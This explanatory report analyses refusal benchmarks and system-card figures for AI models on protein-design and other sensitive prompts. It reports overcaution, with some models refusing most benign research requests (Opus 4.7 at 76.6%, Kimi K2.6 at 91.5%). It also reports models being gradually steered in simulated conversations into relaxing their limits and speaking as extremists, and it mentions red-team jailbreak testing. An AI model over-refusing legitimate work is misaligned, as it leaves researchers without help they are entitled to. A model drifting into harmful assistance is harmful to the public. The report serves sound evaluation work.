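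### Why the refusal rate misranks models

The overall refusal rate rises by the same amount whether a model refuses one more benign prompt or one more dual-use prompt. A model that refuses half of the prompts in every tier scores 50%, and so does a model that answers every benign prompt, refuses half of the borderline ones and refuses every dual-use one.

Youden's J separates these two models. Its main version is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on benign prompts, so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1. The table lists some of the models in order of overall refusal rate.

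| Model | All prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Openly harmful refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.30 |
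| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.00 |

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused almost everything, so it looks like the safest model if refusals are the only measure. Grok 4.20, from xAI, ranked seventh by refusals and first by J. GPT-5.5 refused a larger share of benign prompts (57.9%) than of borderline ones (51.9%), which is hard to reconcile with any policy based on risk.

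J is also a flawed way to rank models because it treats answering a dual-use request as exactly as bad as refusing a benign one. Grok's refusal rate was about 30 percentage points lower than Claude Opus 4.5's on benign prompts, but also 18 points lower on dual-use prompts, so J favours Grok. With equal numbers of each kind of request, a developer who considered answering a dual-use request more than about 1.6 times as bad as refusing a benign one would prefer Opus 4.5.

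The ranking also depends on which prompts count as harmful. If the 15 openly harmful prompts replace the dual-use tier, Gemini 3.1 Pro's J rises from 0.13 to 0.92, second only to Grok's, while GPT-5.4 Mini's falls from 0.38 to 0.06. Gemini recognised openly harmful requests but helped with most work on dangerous targets. Its low score on the main version of J would not be a reason to make it stricter if its developer wants it to help design antidotes to toxins.

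### Partial answers on dangerous targets

Gemini's refusal rate doesn't show how often it only partly answered the dual-use prompts. It gave partial answers to 64.3% of them and full answers to only 16.2%. Nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and gave partial answers to at least 10%.

A partial answer could be a harmless overview or a usable protocol with a warning, and the judges' labels do not distinguish the two. About a third of the partial answers from these nine models cited a safety concern. Weidener and colleagues plan to examine the content of the answers in a later version of the test. Until then, the results don't establish whether Gemini handled dual-use work well or badly.

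OpenAI trains its models to give limited answers to some dual-use requests, yet in one test GPT-5.5 gave partial answers to only 6.8% of these prompts and directly refused 87.2%. A separate filter may have stopped some requests before the model could answer, but the test does not measure that.

The definition of a refusal matters most for models that often redirect the user. The paper's methods section defines refusals as direct refusals and responses with no usable content, while its main tables use direct and indirect refusals. Gemini's refusal rate on dual-use prompts is 17% under the tables' definition and would be about 9% under the methods section's. The Claude models' rate is 100% under both.

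### Claude Opus 4.7

Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, and no prompt went from refused to answered. Of these 23 prompts, 21 were benign and two were borderline. Most asked the model to design a binding protein, a new protein or a protein sequence.

With Opus 4.7, refusals of benign prompts rose from 33.3% to 76.6%, while refusals of dual-use prompts stayed at 100%. Opus 4.7 is therefore not the better model on those two tiers, however they are weighted. Its only possible advantage is that refusals of borderline prompts rose from 91.5% to 96.2%, which helps only if the developer wants to block such work.

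However, Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the test could not measure any improvement in safety. A larger safety margin could cause the extra refusals while also making the model harder to jailbreak. RefusalBench contains no jailbreaks, so it can't show whether the extra refusals came with better protection against misuse. The result does show that refusals of legitimate researchers increased.

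### Filters in front of the model

The change in Opus 4.7 may have come from Anthropic's classifiers rather than the model. Every Claude refusal of the openly harmful prompts was a message from a content filter. In the main test, the judges attributed 99.8% of Claude refusals to a safety policy, which suggests a few standard messages rather than separate decisions.

Weidener and colleagues also repeated 36 of the prompts under four other system prompts, using two Claude models and three from other companies. The Claude models' overall refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points. The other models' rates changed by between 27 and 87 points, mainly because one system prompt included an instruction to refuse when in doubt.

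The Claude models still refused every borderline and dual-use prompt when another system prompt identified the user as a credentialed researcher doing approved work. These refusals are frustrating for real researchers, but anyone can write such a claim, so a filter that accepted it would be easy to bypass.

The filter's refusals depended on the type of task as well as the target organism. Even with benign human targets, the four Claude models refused 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme but only 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure. On borderline targets, they refused 35% of requests for data-analysis scripts and all other requests.

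Claude's RefusalBench scores include the effect of Anthropic's filters. The benchmark therefore compares the services customers could buy in May 2026 and does not isolate how well each company trained its model.

### Sampling error and missing experts

Each tier has only 47 distinct prompts. Weidener and colleagues calculate their margins of error for each model from all 235 attempts, but five attempts at the same prompt usually give similar results. If each prompt counts once, the range for Opus 4.7's benign refusals widens from 71–82% to about 63–86%, which is still far above the rate for Opus 4.6. Grok's lead over Opus 4.5 is less certain, since the gap of 0.12 in J is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 0.09.

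No expert judged whether each refusal was warranted. The tiers come from database labels, which describe the target rather than the danger of the task, so a request to design something that disables a toxin and a request to make the toxin more stable both count as dual-use. The openly harmful prompts are a better test of recall, but there are only 15, and the researchers keep the text private.

The results also cover only the models tested in May, which include none of the Fable or GPT-6 models, although the researchers designed the test to be run repeatedly. Claude Opus 4.8 refused only 7% of benign sequences in *BioFirewall*, the screening test described at the start of this report. That does not show that Anthropic reversed the change in Opus 4.7, because screening a sequence and designing a protein are different tasks.

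### Two pairs of figures for Fable 5.1

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports results on harmful and benign prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Its harmless response rate is the share of harmful prompts where the model's answer did not help with the harm. Anthropic tested each model through its developer API without a system prompt. It also tested the models with the system prompt used on Claude.ai.

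| Model | API: over-refusal | API: harmless responses | Claude.ai: over-refusal | Claude.ai: harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 96.94% | 0.59% | 99.54% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 94.67% | 0.34% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 96.34% | 0.47% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 96.67% | 1.54% | 99.20% |

Fable 5.1 improved the tradeoff on Claude.ai. Refusals fell from 59 to 34 per 10,000 benign prompts, a difference well outside the margins of error, with no real change in harmful responses, which went from 46 to 47 per 10,000 harmful prompts. Fable 5.1 also did better than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on both measures. These results reflect both the model and its system prompt, so a better-written system prompt could explain part of the gain.

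In the API results, by contrast, the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful response rose from 3.06% to 5.33%, an increase of about three quarters. Over-refusal fell by only about one prompt in 10,000, so Fable 5.1 looks less safe and no more helpful.

The Claude.ai system prompt cut Fable 5.1's harmful responses from 533 to 47 per 10,000 harmful prompts and added 34 refusals per 10,000 benign ones. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, as in the worked example at the start of the report, the system prompt would prevent about 49 harmful responses in 10 million requests and cause about 34,000 refusals of benign requests. The real number of refusals would be much lower, because most everyday requests are much less sensitive than the test prompts. Developers who use the API have to write their own instructions to get a similar benefit.

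### A benign test with no room for improvement

A model that already refuses only one benign prompt in 10,000 cannot show much improvement on the same test. The API figures are consistent with two explanations. Fable 5.1 may have become more willing to answer difficult but legitimate requests and produced more harmful responses as a result, which would be a move along the frontier. Or it may have become worse at recognising harm without becoming more helpful.

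A harder test could show whether the fall in harmless responses came with some gain in helpfulness. It might include a question from a needle-exchange worker about preventing infections, or from a teacher about how extremists recruit students. If Fable 5 refused many such requests and Fable 5.1 answered them, that would show a gain. FalseReject is an existing test of this kind.

The low over-refusal rates also leave out blocks by the production classifiers, which account for most of the blocks that users complain about. Anthropic's original system card for Fable 5 described its over-refusal as very low, but Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions in its tests, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Both can be true because the system card measured the model's own refusals and Vals AI measured refusals by the complete product, which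 is the figure a biologist needs when choosing a model.

### Partial answers behind the fall

Fable 5.1 scored lower than Opus 5 on the API. Anthropic attributes most of the gap to prompts about illegal drugs, and smaller parts of it to prompts about disordered eating and targeted violence. It does not give the same breakdown for Fable 5.1 against Fable 5. Fable 5.1 often refused the explicit request but then gave practical details about something closely related. In one case, it declined to name a dose for injection but described how to make an injection safer.

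Anthropic grades these answers strictly to detect a wide range of possible failures. Many of the answers it marked as harmful discouraged drug use, and a public health worker might consider some of them good advice. The fall therefore partly reflects a disagreement over policy, as well as a loss of safety. Partial answers are also hard to score. RefusalBench does not count them as refusals, however little they reveal, while Anthropic's test can count them as harmful even when they begin with a refusal.

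The results for disordered eating suggest that the same problem affects the comparison with Fable 5. On the API, the rate of harmless responses fell from 97.88% for Fable 5 to 95.69% for Fable 5.1, and neither model refused any benign prompts. With the Claude.ai system prompt, the rate fell only from 99.64% to 99.43%, within the margin of error.

Drugs and eating disorders are serious subjects, but they differ greatly from the weapons and cyberattacks that the production classifiers target. The system card's longer conversations, in which a simulated user gradually steers the model towards harm, are more relevant to serious misuse. In these conversations on the API, the new model did worse than its predecessor on biological weapons, surveillance and violent extremism.

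Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had already set. It was also slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as academic work. It still declined to provide the most dangerous practical steps. The system prompt and production safeguards reduced these problems, but the results suggest that some of the fall in safety was real.

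### Valid and invalid comparisons

Comparisons between developers' models are most reliable when the same testers send the same prompts and apply the same grading rules. RefusalBench meets these conditions, so it supports the claim that GPT-5.5 refused far more benign protein-design requests than Gemini 3.1 Pro did in May 2026. It does not show that OpenAI's models refuse more in other subjects, or that the difference in protein design still exists.

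The developers' own figures do not meet these conditions. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-6 Astra over-refused 2.2% of benign prompts and responded safely to 99.8% of severe-risk ones. Fable 5.1's API figures, from Anthropic's tests, are 0% and 94.67%. OpenAI's prompts cover only biology, while Anthropic's cover 16 policy areas, and each company grades answers against its own policy. Astra looks safer and less helpful than Fable on these figures, but the difference could disappear or reverse on a shared test.

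Comparisons between versions from one developer are more reliable when the figures come from the same system card. Anthropic updates its tests and reruns older models, so Fable 5's scores in the Fable 5.1 card differ from those published at its launch. Comparing the models' launch figures would therefore mix changes in the model with changes in the test. The settings also need to match. Fable 5.1 on Claude.ai would appear much safer than Fable 5 on the API, mostly because of the system prompt.

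Even a valid comparison between versions does not identify which technique caused a change, because versions can differ in much more than their safety training, as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 do. To isolate a technique's effect, a developer has to hold everything else constant, as Yuan and colleagues did with the controlled pair of models for GPT-5.

None of the refusal tests measures how hard the safeguards are to defeat. The number of hours experts spend attacking a model helps fill this gap, but these figures are comparable only when the testers have similar skill, tools and goals. Neither Trajectory Labs' test of Fable 5.1 nor the much longer bug bounty for Fable 5 produced a universal jailbreak. Each total is therefore only a lower limit on the time those testers would need to find one, and the bug bounty's larger total does not show that Fable 5 was harder to attack.
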